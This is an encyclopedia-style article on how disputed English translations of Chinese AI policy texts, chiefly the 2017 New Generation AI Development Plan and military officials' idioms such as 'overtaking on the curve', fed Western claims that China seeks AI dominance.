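# Mistranslations and disputed translations behind Western claims about China's AI intentions

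## How Chinese AI policy texts reach English readers

The Chinese government and the Chinese Communist Party publish a great deal of policy on artificial intelligence (AI), nearly all of it first in Chinese. Many of the officials, journalists and researchers who argue in English about what China wants from AI cannot read Chinese and rely on translations. Much of their argument now depends on a small number of translated phrases, which some readers take as evidence that China plans to dominate AI and others as evidence that it worries about AI's dangers. Plain mistranslation is rare in these cases. More often, the Chinese can be translated in several ways and the translator had to choose one.

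A single sentence is enough to show the difficulty. It comes from China's State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, or "the 2017 plan" for short. The State Council is China's cabinet. The second paragraph of the plan's first chapter opens like this:

| 人工智能 | 成为 | 国际 | 竞争 | 的 | 新 | 焦点 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rengong zhineng* | *chengwei* | *guoji* | *jingzheng* | *de* | *xin* | *jiaodian* |
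| artificial intelligence | become | international | competition | (ties the words before it to the noun) | new | focus |

The verb has no tense, so "becomes", "has become" and "is becoming" are all possible. Chinese has no articles, and the noun at the end has no plural ending, so the seven words in the table could describe AI as *a* new focus of international competition, *the* new focus, or *one of the* new focuses.

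Published translations differ. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "a new focus", while Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo wrote "the new focus" in their translation for the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, China's State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In the next paragraph, the Chinese uses the same grammatical pattern (人工智能成为经济发展的新引擎), but the three translators wrote "a new engine of economic development". Perhaps they felt that an economy can have several engines but a competition only one focus, which is reasonable, though the Chinese does not make this distinction.

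A Chinese writer can rule out the meaning "the" by adding *zhiyi* (之一), "one of", after the noun. Numerals and words like "this" also narrow the meaning, but speakers mostly leave such markers out. In *Computational Modelling of Plurality and Definiteness in Chinese Noun Phrases*, Liu, Chen and van Deemter (2024) matched about 124,000 Chinese noun phrases from television subtitles with their English counterparts. Only about 12 percent of the Chinese phrases showed explicitly whether they were singular or plural, and about 16 percent whether they were definite (roughly, "the") or indefinite ("a"). Native speakers then judged 200 of the phrases, with two readers for each phrase. Both readers agreed with the English version on singular or plural in 74 percent of cases, and on definiteness in 53 percent.

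Context helps a good deal in deciding whether a Chinese noun is definite. BERT, a language model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same material, matched the English translation's choice about 82 percent of the time. That material was subtitles, and State Council drafters presumably choose their words more carefully than scriptwriters do. But the grammar is the same, so an argument that depends on "the" in an English version of a Chinese plan, as happened with the 2017 plan's goal for 2030, depends on a word that the translator supplied.

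### The translators

A *rendering* is the English wording a translator chooses for a Chinese phrase, whether or not other wordings would serve as well. An *official translation* is an English version issued by a Chinese state body or state news agency. Beijing provides these for documents such as defense white papers and the premier's yearly report to the legislature. They are good evidence of what the government is content for foreigners to read, but slightly weaker evidence of what the Chinese means to the officials who must act on it, because the translators are writing for foreign readers.

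Outsiders translate many of the other texts. The State Council released the 2017 plan on July 20, 2017, and twelve days later DigiChina, a project then based at the Washington think tank New America and now at Stanford University, had a full English translation. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania. They took responsibility for any errors and gave an e-mail address for comments. They first called it the "Next Generation" plan, but DigiChina changed this to "New Generation" in 2018 to match its other work. *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Webster, who now edits DigiChina, as saying that translation had become "a little less important" to the project, which now publishes periodic reports on particular regulatory subjects.

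Jeff Ding edits ChinAI, a weekly newsletter that collects translations of Chinese writing on AI and exchanges material with DigiChina. For example, ChinAI published an English translation of part of a lecture on AI that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave to the standing committee of China's legislature. DigiChina later published the finished translation as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

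The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is one of two institutions that work closer to American policymakers. It has a fairly routine process for translating Chinese documents. For example, an outside language firm translated the Ministry of Education's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, CSET's translation lead edited the translation, and the published version links to the Chinese so that readers can check it. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2023) lists seven full-length white papers on the AI industry, most of them from think tanks with government ties, and CSET was still publishing translations of government plans in 2026.

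The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) is part of the US Department of the Air Force. Its series "In Their Own Words" mixes textbooks from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, with speeches by the Party leader Xi Jinping, laws, newspaper articles and official translations. It also reposts work by DigiChina and CSET, and once reposted a draft that an employee of Xinhua, the state news agency, had translated into English for a private newsletter. Readers therefore have to check who translated each text and from which version.

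CASI introduces the series with the claim that the Party and the PLA regard Chinese characters as "their first cipher", a way of hiding their thinking from the West. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organization RAND, argues instead that Party language is coded but not secret, because leaders announce it openly to the officials who must act on it. Wang's account is surely more accurate for the documents discussed here. A line under the covering notice of the 2017 plan, for example, marks the plan for public release.

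Some translators work on these texts because they are concerned about dangerous AI. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Its issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) goes through all 30 mentions of AI in China's plan for 2026 to 2030. One is a call to explore paths toward 通用人工智能. Concordia AI translates the term as "AGI", which usually means a machine with general, human-like ability, but warns that the Chinese could equally be translated as "general artificial intelligence" and need not have the same connotations.

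Language models now do some of the translation. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) ran the PLA's 2020 strategy textbook through an automated engine, and in *In Their Own Words* it warns readers to expect "inconsistencies and errors". In *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation*, Li and Brom (2025) tested six language-model platforms and three older translation tools by translating Chinese texts into English and back, then comparing the results with the originals. They found continuing trouble with specialized terms. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, but even with better models, this method can miss a doubtful choice of article. "A new focus" and "the new focus" both translate back into Chinese as 新焦点, so either could get a perfect score.

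### Which documents carry weight

Even an accurate translation can mislead readers who do not know who issued the original text. Wang gives the highest rank to documents that the Party leadership approves collectively: reports to the Party Congress, which meets every five years; five-year plans; and communiqués from full meetings ("plenums") of the Central Committee. CSIS, a Washington think tank with its own translation project, calls the Congress report "arguably the most authoritative" document. Drafting a Congress report takes about a year and draws several thousand suggested revisions.

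The Central Committee's formal decisions also go through long drafting, and single adjectives in them matter. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" (基础性) to "decisive" (决定性), and official outlets then explained at length why the new word was correct. Such set phrases are called *tifa* (提法). Officials repeat them verbatim to show that they have accepted the policy.

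A State Council plan carries the authority of the central government. The notice at the front of the 2017 plan instructs every provincial government and ministry to implement it. The plan is still a statement of goals, and DigiChina's translators introduced it as an "aspirational document". Ministries then fill in the detail for their own fields. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) contains one example, a three-year plan from the industry ministry with measurable targets up to 2020.

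A speech by the top leader ranks high, and under Xi the Party checks its own regulations and policy documents against his speeches. But a leader's phrase gains full standing only when it appears in the Party's collective documents, and that can be slow. Deng Xiaoping championed the formula that "peace and development" were the theme of the times, against Mao Zedong's "war and revolution". The formula was in a plenum communiqué in 1978 but, by Wang's account, entered a Congress report only in 1987, because Party leaders still disagreed about it.

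In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main paper, unsigned editorials carry more authority than articles by a "commentator", and both carry more than ordinary signed pieces. Wang calls an article semi-authoritative when an influential official publishes it under his own name in a lesser Party paper. Such an article gives one of several views that leaders may be considering.

Military writing requires the most care. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that PLA officers who theorize "loosely and grandiosely" in print "are often speaking only for themselves". Mattis (2015) likewise argues in *Observations on PLA Studies* that PLA publications have become too numerous since the 1990s to be taken at face value. An institutional textbook such as *The Science of Military Strategy* deserves more trust than an officer's column, but readers still have to check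 which institution published it. The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences publishes a book with that title roughly every fifteen years, but the 2020 book that CASI translated by machine came from the PLA's National Defense University.

Several foreign analysts saw significance in how often *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", appeared in the 2022 Congress report: 91 times, up from 54 in 2017. Wang rejects word counts and looks instead at where a set phrase came from, whether other leaders adopt it, and whether it enters the standard passages of the major documents.

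### Three kinds of fault

A translator can mislead English readers by choosing a word that the Chinese does not support in any context. For example, if a ministry orders a *shidian* (试点), a pilot project, and the translator writes "weapons test site", anyone with a dictionary can confirm the error.

A translator's choice of word can also be defensible but one-sided. If a mayor calls a foreign chipmaker a *duishou* (对手), which can mean "competitor" or "adversary", a translator who writes "adversary" is using a correct dictionary meaning. A critic would have to point to the rest of the speech, to how officials use the word elsewhere, or to the fact that English readers never learn there was a choice. "The new focus" in the 2017 plan is a minor fault of this kind.

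Readers may also misjudge the context or source of an accurate translation. For example, a foreign newspaper might report a retired colonel's accurately translated column about robot soldiers as China's war plan, an error that a better translation would not prevent.

A single case can combine a one-sided translation of a word with an obscure article that readers mistake for policy. The translation then does more damage, and the remedy depends on which problem did most of the harm.

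### The race narrative and the safety-cooperation case

Disputes over these phrases matter because people cite the phrases as evidence for two larger claims. The *race narrative* is the claim that China is racing the United States for dominance in AI, so the United States must race too. One could accept the statement about Chinese intentions and still reject the recommendation for American policy. The *safety-cooperation case* is the claim that Chinese leaders share enough concern about dangerous AI for agreements with them to be possible. This is a weaker claim than that they will sign or keep such agreements.

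The two claims are not strict opposites, since a government may want to lead in a technology and also fear accidents with it, much as rival nuclear powers built arsenals and negotiated limits on them. Webster's impressions of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which he shared with Hendrix, fit neither claim neatly. He said people in the Chinese AI industry knew very well that American semiconductor controls aimed to hold them back, and felt the competition in that sense, but it was "not the centerpiece". The talk in Shanghai was more about improving factories and power systems than about beating anyone. America's AI Action Plan, released the same month, had "Winning the race" on its cover, while the plan for global AI governance that China released at the conference was cooperative throughout. Webster also thought the Chinese plan was "pretty fluffy", with no specific commitment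 by the Chinese government.

Both camps can find support in the 2017 plan. In the paragraph on international competition, the State Council describes the major developed countries as trying to take the lead in AI and concludes that China must seize the strategic initiative. Three paragraphs later, it warns that AI may disrupt employment, law, privacy and international norms, and calls for precautions to minimize the risks.

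## The 2017 plan's goal for 2030: "the primary" or "a major" AI innovation center

China's State Council wrote in its 2017 plan that by 2030 China should 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心: *chengwei* ("become"), *shijie* ("world"), *zhuyao* ("main", "primary" or "major"), *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"), *chuangxin* ("innovation") and *zhongxin* ("center"). The dispute is over how to translate *zhuyao* and whether to add "a" or "the".

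The Chinese government's English website carried a summary of the plan, China's State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), on July 20, 2017, the day the plan was released. Zhang (2017) reported the plan the same day in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* for China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Xinhua, the state news agency, followed two days later with *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). DigiChina's full translation came with an analysis by the same four translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017). One of the four, Elsa Kania, used her own wording in her part of the analysis and again in an article that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, excerpted as CNAS's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018). Xinhua's *China accelerates AI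 development to build AI innovation center* (2024) came much later.

| Date | Source | Wording of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| July 20, 2017 | China's State Council, English website | "a global innovation center in this field" |
| July 20, 2017 | Zhang | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" |
| July 22, 2017 | Xinhua | "a major center for AI innovation" |
| 2017 | China's State Council, translated by Sapio, Chen and Lo | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" |
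| August 1, 2017 | DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| August 1, 2017 | Kania, in Creemers and colleagues | a "premier innovation center" |
| February 13, 2018 | Kania, in CNAS | "the world's premier AI innovation center" |
| April 6, 2024 | Xinhua | "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center" |

The three official versions from July 2017 all use "a" or "an", and only Xinhua's translates *zhuyao* with an adjective. Xinhua's report gives mixed evidence on whether officials were softening the goal for foreigners. In it, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, said China did not mean to challenge "the international status of certain countries", but Xinhua also wrote that China would be "leading the world in AI technology and applications by 2030". In 2024 Xinhua used "a" and "the" two paragraphs apart, apparently without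 noticing a difference.

Some reports outside China went further than any of the translators. Feldman (2017), writing for TOP500, a website that ranks supercomputers, described a plan "to become the world leader in artificial intelligence". The article appeared on July 31, a day before DigiChina published its translation, so the wording cannot have come from DigiChina's "primary". Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of government measures that affect trade, gave the goal as "unquestioned world leader", though nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "unquestioned".

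### *Zhuyao* and the missing article

Part of the difficulty comes from *shijie* ("world"), which stands before the adjective *zhuyao* ("primary" or "major") with no preposition or possessive ending. Translators can render it as "global" or "the world's". An English possessive makes the noun after it definite, so "the world's major center" means a single center even though *zhuyao* is translated as "major", whereas "a major global center" leaves room for others.

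The State Council used the same pair of words, 世界主要, in the plan's paragraph on international competition, in the phrase 世界主要发达国家. DigiChina and Sapio, Chen and Lo both translate this as "the world's major developed countries." "Primary" would be wrong there because the phrase clearly refers to more than one country, so *zhuyao* after *shijie* can refer to several members of a leading group. Readers infer the plural because they know the world has several developed countries. They have no such knowledge about the 2030 goal, because the world might have one main center of AI innovation or three.

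The drafters' description of AI's growing role in the economy also supports a stronger reading. By 2020 the AI industry should be a 重要 (*zhongyao*, "important") point of economic growth. By 2025 AI should be the 主要 (*zhuyao*) force behind industrial upgrading, which both full translations render as "the main driving force". The drafters evidently considered *zhuyao* stronger than "important", and "major" doesn't convey this because it can mean little more than "big" in English.

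One more word in the 2017 plan's phrase would have settled the question. Adding *zhiyi* ("one of") after "center" would have made China one of several, and adding *zui* (最, "most") before *zhuyao* would have put it alone at the top. The phrase includes neither. Chinese leaders have set the same kind of goal for science as a whole, to become a 世界主要科学中心, but that phrase has the same ambiguity, so citing it doesn't resolve what the plan means.

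The closest English is probably "a main world center for AI innovation", but that is awkward, and translators understandably avoided it. DigiChina's "the world's primary" is defensible, but it reads as a claim to sole first place, and someone who has only the English cannot know that the Chinese leaves this open. "A major" slightly understates the goal.

Kania's use of "premier" shows how much the choice between "a" and "the" affects the meaning. In August 2017 she wrote about China becoming "a" premier innovation center, which could have rivals. *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), another of her articles, reprinted in the trade magazine 中国经贸聚焦, has "the" premier global center, as does the 2018 CNAS excerpt in slightly different words. All three use "premier" and are based on the same Chinese wording.

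### "World-leading level" and "first-mover advantage"

In the same sentence, the State Council wrote that Chinese AI should "reach a world-leading level overall" (总体达到世界领先水平) by 2030. *Lingxian* (领先) means to lead or be ahead. Both Chinese and English readers can take "world-leading" to mean in first place or among the leaders. The phrase is easier to interpret alongside the plan's two earlier stages.

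| Stage | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | in step with the world's advanced level (世界先进水平) | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | some technologies and applications at a world-leading level (世界领先水平) | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

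Under the plan, China would first keep pace, then lead in some areas, then lead overall. Other passages suggest that the drafters did not reserve *lingxian* for first place. They described China's speech and image recognition as already "world-leading" (世界领先) in 2017. They also wanted a number of "globally leading" (全球领先) AI companies by 2020, which could all be in the front rank but could not all be first. The stated aim of the plan's research tasks was 跻身世界前列, which means getting into the world's front ranks and implies that others are already there.

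Some of the wording does suggest that China was aiming for first place. Under the plan, China would lead new trends in AI worldwide and, by 2030, occupy the "commanding heights" (制高点) of the technology, a phrase that suggests a single leader. But the same bullet point calls for "important" influence on international AI research, which is a modest goal for a country that expects to lead the field alone. On balance, more of the plan fits the reading that China aimed to be in the front rank.

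Both full translations leave *zongti* (总体), "overall", out of the 2030 goal. The word allows for branches of AI in which China would still trail. *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a three-line summary on the Chinese law website China Justice Observer, keeps it, saying that Chinese AI "will generally be world-leading". Elsewhere in the 2030 stage, Sapio, Chen and Lo translated 国际领先水平, the "leading" level, as "the international advanced level", which removes the distinction between "advanced" and "leading" on which the three stages depend.

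The plan's output targets are sums of money. They don't specify a share of the world market or compare China with another country, so they don't claim first place. The plan never mentions the United States by name. It refers to "developed countries" as a group and acknowledges that China lagged behind them.

"First-mover advantage" is a sound translation of 先发优势 (*xianfa youshi*). Both full translations use it, and there is no serious alternative. In business English, the term means the benefit a firm gets from entering a market early, which it may well lose later. In Chinese, the term has an opposite, 后发优势 (*houfa youshi*), the latecomer's advantage of copying what others have already worked out. China had been the latecomer for decades, and the State Council was proposing that it be early in AI. The State Council wrote of "building" this advantage after listing the original research, core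 algorithms, high-end chips and top talent that China still lacked.

English readers tend to see two separate parts of the plan joined together. The State Council put the first-mover advantage in the plan's opening paragraph, as one of several reasons for having a plan, and again among the basic principles. The innovation center comes later, in the 2030 stage. Creemers and colleagues linked the two in their introduction, where China is to pursue the advantage "to become" the world's primary center, and Kania makes the same connection in a reprinted article. This is a fair enough summary of Chinese hopes, but the analysts added the "to", which makes a loose collection of hopes look more like a strategy for beating somebody.

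### From "primary center" to "dominate"

The word "dominate" came from Eric Schmidt, not from any translator in the table. Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in 2017 chaired both its parent company, Alphabet, and an outside advisory board for the Pentagon. That November he spoke at a CNAS conference on AI and security (transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). He said he had read China's strategy and that it was "pretty simple". In his summary, China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He stressed that the Chinese government itself had said so.

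Schmidt's version of the first stage is accurate, since being in step with the world's advanced level means having caught up. For 2025, the State Council wrote that *some* technologies and applications would reach a world-leading level. Schmidt dropped the "some" and added the "us". For 2030, he replaced a center of innovation with control of an industry, which even the strongest translation of *zhuyao* doesn't support. A place can be the primary center of a field without dominating it, as Göttingen was for mathematics in the early twentieth century.

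Schmidt's own forecast was milder than the one he attributed to Beijing. Asked by an audience member about the next five years, he expected the American lead to last through them, with the two countries perhaps level at the end. He openly called for a national AI strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, and he compared the moment to the launch of Sputnik. He said "I don't care how we get there," meaning that the country could act from fear or from a wish to lead.

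Schmidt had already described China's goals in stronger terms than the plan did, and reporters made them stronger still. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented his paraphrase of a Chinese timetable as his own prediction. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence*, attributed the ambition to China's armed forces instead of its cabinet, although one of the plan's six groups of tasks does provide for military uses of AI. Citing the Pentagon's news service, the Examiner also reported that China's stated goals included overtaking the United States "by as soon as 2020". The State Council had hoped only to keep pace by that year.

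In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, noted that Schmidt had used the plan as proof of a Chinese threat to American leadership, and that high-ranking American military leaders were citing it as evidence that the United States was falling behind in this century's "space race". Sheehan quoted the goal in DigiChina's wording, "world's primary AI innovation center".

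By 2025 a similar claim was in the annual threat assessment that American intelligence agencies prepare for Congress. According to the *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, China "almost certainly" has a national strategy "to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power" by 2030. A year later the director, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the next assessment to the House intelligence committee and said that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). She too presented this as an assessment, but without the "almost certainly".

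These statements are not clearly mistranslations, because the agencies did not cite the 2017 plan in the passage on AI and may have had secret evidence about what Chinese leaders want. Still, 2030 is the plan's date, and it is hard to think of another public Chinese document that could be the source of the claim. If the plan is the source, the claim depends heavily on the English word "the", since China could become "a major center" without displacing the United States.

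News coverage dropped most of the remaining caution. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, changed "most influential" to "top" in its account of the 2025 assessment, *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, says intel chiefs* (2025). Defense One (2026) recalled that the agencies had "highlighted" China's strategy to displace the United States, which suggests a known document rather than an inference. New Kerala, an Indian site, headlined its story on Gabbard's testimony *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* (2026). The story also mentioned "AI dominance", so Schmidt's idea was circulating again more than eight years after his speech, now attributed to American intelligence.

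DigiChina's "primary" made some of this easier, but it was readers who turned a center of innovation into dominance. Translating the phrase as "a major center" would probably not have prevented that. Feldman had already used "world leader" before DigiChina published its translation.

### An ambitious plan, and its Chinese readers

The race narrative still has support if the 2030 goal is translated as "a major" rather than "the primary" AI innovation center. In the plan, the Chinese government admits to serious gaps in theory, chips and talent but proposes to reach a world-leading level overall within thirteen years, which is ambitious in any translation. An American official who had read only Xinhua's summary would have had good reason to worry about losing a lead. Kania, who helped to translate the whole plan, thought it "clear that China aspires to lead the world in next-generation AI"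 and considered it possible that China would surpass the United States. Even Sheehan, who was trying to correct foreign misunderstandings of the plan, summarized its last stage as becoming "the clear world leader in AI".

The plan is therefore still ambitious under the weaker translations, but they don't support the claim that China set out to take America's position. That claim is important to the race narrative because it makes Chinese progress an American loss by definition. If China instead aimed to be one of the leading countries, an American government might still decide to race, but it would have to justify racing on other grounds, such as what China could do with the technology.

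Rogier Creemers, one of Kania's co-translators, wrote in the translators' joint analysis that it would be an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". He thought Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an aging population, traffic in the largest cities and the conduct of civil servants. He compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus, and thought some of its phrases were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that works by consensus. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions from the adjective *zhuyao*, which may not reflect any decision about how many centers the world should have. Creemers still took the plan seriously, because officials had spent real political capital on drafting it and would spend real money on carrying it out.

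Paul Triolo and Graham Webster pointed to the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology. They argued that the ministry was losing influence and that the plan tied AI to nearly every other program in the science bureaucracy. A ministry in that position has a motive to write ambitious goals into a plan. Triolo and Webster also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole, since many applications depend on local data. For instance, a company with the best language software for Chinese users could not necessarily sell the same service in other languages.

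Sheehan's account best explains how the plan could matter in China even though no one had settled what its headline goal meant. By his count, the section on strategic objectives, which contains the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, takes up 530 words in English. The section on tasks takes up 6,704, and in it the State Council listed hundreds of things it wanted to see, including maritime robots, smart fisheries, parcel sorting and brain-inspired chips. The headline goals attracted most of the foreign attention, but they were too abstract to guide a Chinese mayor, for whom the list of tasks was much more useful. The Party evaluates and promotes local officials partly on results, and the plan gave ambitious officials a new way to stand out.

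Sheehan thought private companies would do most of the work in AI, and Beijing could only encourage local governments to help them. He made an exception for AI chips and military projects, where Beijing gave more direct orders. Foreigners tended to picture something like China's high-speed rail network, which central officials designed and state companies mostly built, and Sheehan thought this misleading. In his examples from the plan's first months, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. He expected a good deal of waste and corruption. He also thought the method suited the plan's economic goals better than its technological ones, since subsidies can spread a proven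 technology but cannot be relied on to produce a scientific breakthrough.

On this account, the 2030 goal mainly signaled that AI now had the central government's backing, and "a main center" and "the main center" convey that equally well. The signal was strong. In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" policy on spreading AI through the economy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan still ranked that policy below the 2017 plan, and he expected it to set off a chain of more specific policies, as the 2017 plan had.

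In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China's "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan 2026) notes that this figure is more than double the 2017 plan's target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025. Taken at face value, Xi's figure also meets the plan's 2030 target about four years early.

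The comparison is loose, because the "smart economy" may include more than the "core AI industry" of 2017, and Chinese figures for the sector vary with the definition. In its April 2024 article, Xinhua reported 2,200 "AI enterprises" in one paragraph and more than 4,300 "related enterprises" in another. It also put the core industry at 500 billion yuan, so by the industry ministry's figures China had passed the 2025 target well ahead of schedule. Yet some experts in the same article saw a gap between China and other countries in underlying algorithms and in key hardware and software, the kind of weakness the State Council had listed in 2017.

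## "Overtaking on the curve" and "leapfrogging"

The State Council wanted China to go from lagging in AI to a world-leading level in thirteen years. A popular phrase among Chinese officials and businesspeople for gaining ground that fast is 弯道超车 (*wandao chaoche*). *Wandao* is a bend in a road, and *chaoche* is the everyday verb for overtaking another vehicle. A driver who cannot pass the car in front on a straight may manage it on a bend, where the leader has to brake. Applied to companies or countries, the phrase means passing a leader when conditions change for everybody. English translators usually write "on the curve", but "on the bend" is clearer because "curve" can suggest a line on a graph.

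"Overtaking on the curve" was a business cliché before it was used much about AI. Quartz, in *"New normal" and "overtaking on the bend" are among the new entries*, reported that a Chinese dictionary had added the phrase, and that its use in the *People's Daily* rose sharply after 2015, the year of the industrial policy "Made in China 2025". Quartz gave electric-car batteries as an example of success. Western carmakers concentrated on nickel-based batteries, while Chinese firms backed lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are cheaper but hold less energy for their weight. Tesla and Ford later adopted them. Quartz gave semiconductors as an example of an industry in which China had not overtaken its competitors.

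The image doesn't specify whether the follower gets past by driving well or because the leader drives badly. It also doesn't specify who is in front, since the *che* in *chaoche* just means "vehicle". The image is also awkward because passing on a bend is dangerous, and China's road traffic law lists bends among the places where drivers may not overtake.

### Changing lanes and skipping stages

A newer variant, 换道超车 (*huandao chaoche*), means "changing lanes to overtake". In business, overtaking on the curve means passing competitors while using the same technology as them. *Chinese innovation overtakes by changing lanes*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, explains changing lanes as pursuing a different technology or business model where competitors already have a mature system. Its examples include Chinese AI companies' decision to release their models openly, and solar power, in which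 Chinese firms built a complete supply chain and cut costs through mass production rather than relying only on making better cells in the laboratory.

By this definition, the battery Quartz described was a change of lane, since it used different chemistry. People evidently don't distinguish strictly between the two phrases, so it would be unwise to base an argument on which one an official chose.

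"Leapfrog development" is the usual English for 跨越式发展 (*kuayueshi fazhan*). *Kuayue* means to stride or leap across something. In this phrase it normally refers to skipping a stage of development, as when a country adopts mobile phones without first laying telephone lines to every village. Development economists also call this "leapfrogging", so the translation is sound. But leapfrog is also a game in which one child vaults over another, so readers of an article about China and the United States will naturally picture China vaulting over the United States. The State Council's 2017 plan used the phrase alongside a leap in "national competitiveness" (国家竞争力), so the drafters had competition in mind, though they named no rival.

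Americans also use "leapfrog" to describe their own plans, and people tend to use the word when they think they are behind. RAND's *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* proposes large, risky investments in a few technologies, on the grounds that China already leads in several dozen areas and could overtake the United States in more.

### General Liu Guozhi and the bend

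Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. He used *wandao chaoche* about military AI at least twice in 2017, and the published English translations have rather different meanings.

Kania (2017), one of the translators of the 2017 plan, quoted the earlier remark in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for CNAS. According to the report, Liu said that the PLA, faced with disruptive technology, must "seize the opportunity to change paradigms (弯道超车)", and added, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania had already quoted this warning in June 2017, in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*.

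The later remark is the headline of a CCTV News item from October 22, 2017: 军事智能化发展是我军弯道超车的战略机遇. In Kania's 2021 translation, military "intelligentisation" (roughly, equipping the armed forces with AI) gives the PLA a strategic opportunity "to turn sharply to surpass". Her rendering of the idiom changed, but she was translating a different sentence. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, has a third version, in which Liu calls the change a "rare opportunity".

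| Published | Translator | Rendering of 弯道超车 | What Liu seems to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Kania | "change paradigms" | The PLA should change how wars are fought |
| 2021 | Kania | "turn sharply to surpass" | The PLA can get ahead by a sudden change of course |
| 2024 | Bresnick | "overtake [competitors] on the curve" | The PLA can pass its rivals while conditions are changing |

"Change paradigms" leaves out the idea of overtaking. Kania probably chose the phrase to fit the next sentence, which is about disruption, and she explained the driving image in a footnote. But anyone who reads only the main text will think that Liu, a general, wanted to transform warfare. In the Chinese, he was talking about taking advantage of a transformation he thought was already on its way. The translation makes him sound more radical about war and less competitive than he was.

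"Turn sharply to surpass" restores the idea of competition, but it makes the driver do the turning. In the Chinese image, the road bends and everyone on it has to follow. The bend stands for AI, which the PLA did not choose and cannot avoid. This is an important part of Liu's point, and readers will miss it if they take "turn sharply" to mean a clever maneuver.

Bresnick's version is the best of the three because it keeps both the bend and the overtaking, and uses square brackets to show that the translator supplied "competitors". Liu presumably had the United States in mind, since Kania reports that the PLA regards the US military as its "powerful adversary" (强敌) and measures itself against it.

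In her notes to the 2021 translation, Kania described two cars racing toward a corner, one of which cuts inside the other, and wrote that she was open to other suggestions. One would be to keep the image: "the development of military AI is our military's strategic opportunity to overtake on the bend". This is as natural in English as in Chinese, and it keeps the implication, lost in "change paradigms", that a driver who hopes to overtake is behind.

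Liu had reason to think so. In Kania's account, the PLA had failed to keep pace when information technology changed warfare, and its strategists feared another "generational gap" with the United States and a "technological surprise attack". Given that history, "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" sounds as much like alarm as ambition.

The remarks carry more weight than a retired officer's would, because Liu ran the commission responsible for military science and technology. But they don't establish a formal strategy for AI, and Kania wrote in 2017 that the PLA did not appear to have one. An editor may also have influenced the wording of the October headline.

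### The idiom as evidence in Washington

American analysts have used these phrases to support the claim that China intends to surpass the United States. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania warned that the PLA was trying to "overtake, rather than just catch up with or match" American progress in AI. She had read many Chinese military sources, so her judgment doesn't depend on Liu's idiom, but his remark is some of the most quotable support for it.

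Rush Doshi, then at the Brookings Institution, told a US Senate committee in 2020 that China was pursuing a "state-backed effort to displace the United States from global technology leadership". In his testimony, *The United States, China, and the contest for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he cited, among other evidence, a commentary on the website of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The commentary argued that a new technological revolution would favor China's institutions and help it achieve "overtaking by curve". Doshi explained this idiom as sprinting ahead when a competitor "slows down or mishandles a turn". His explanation puts more emphasis on the leader's mistakes than Kania's image of a car cutting inside, and it fits a commentary about the superiority of China's political system.

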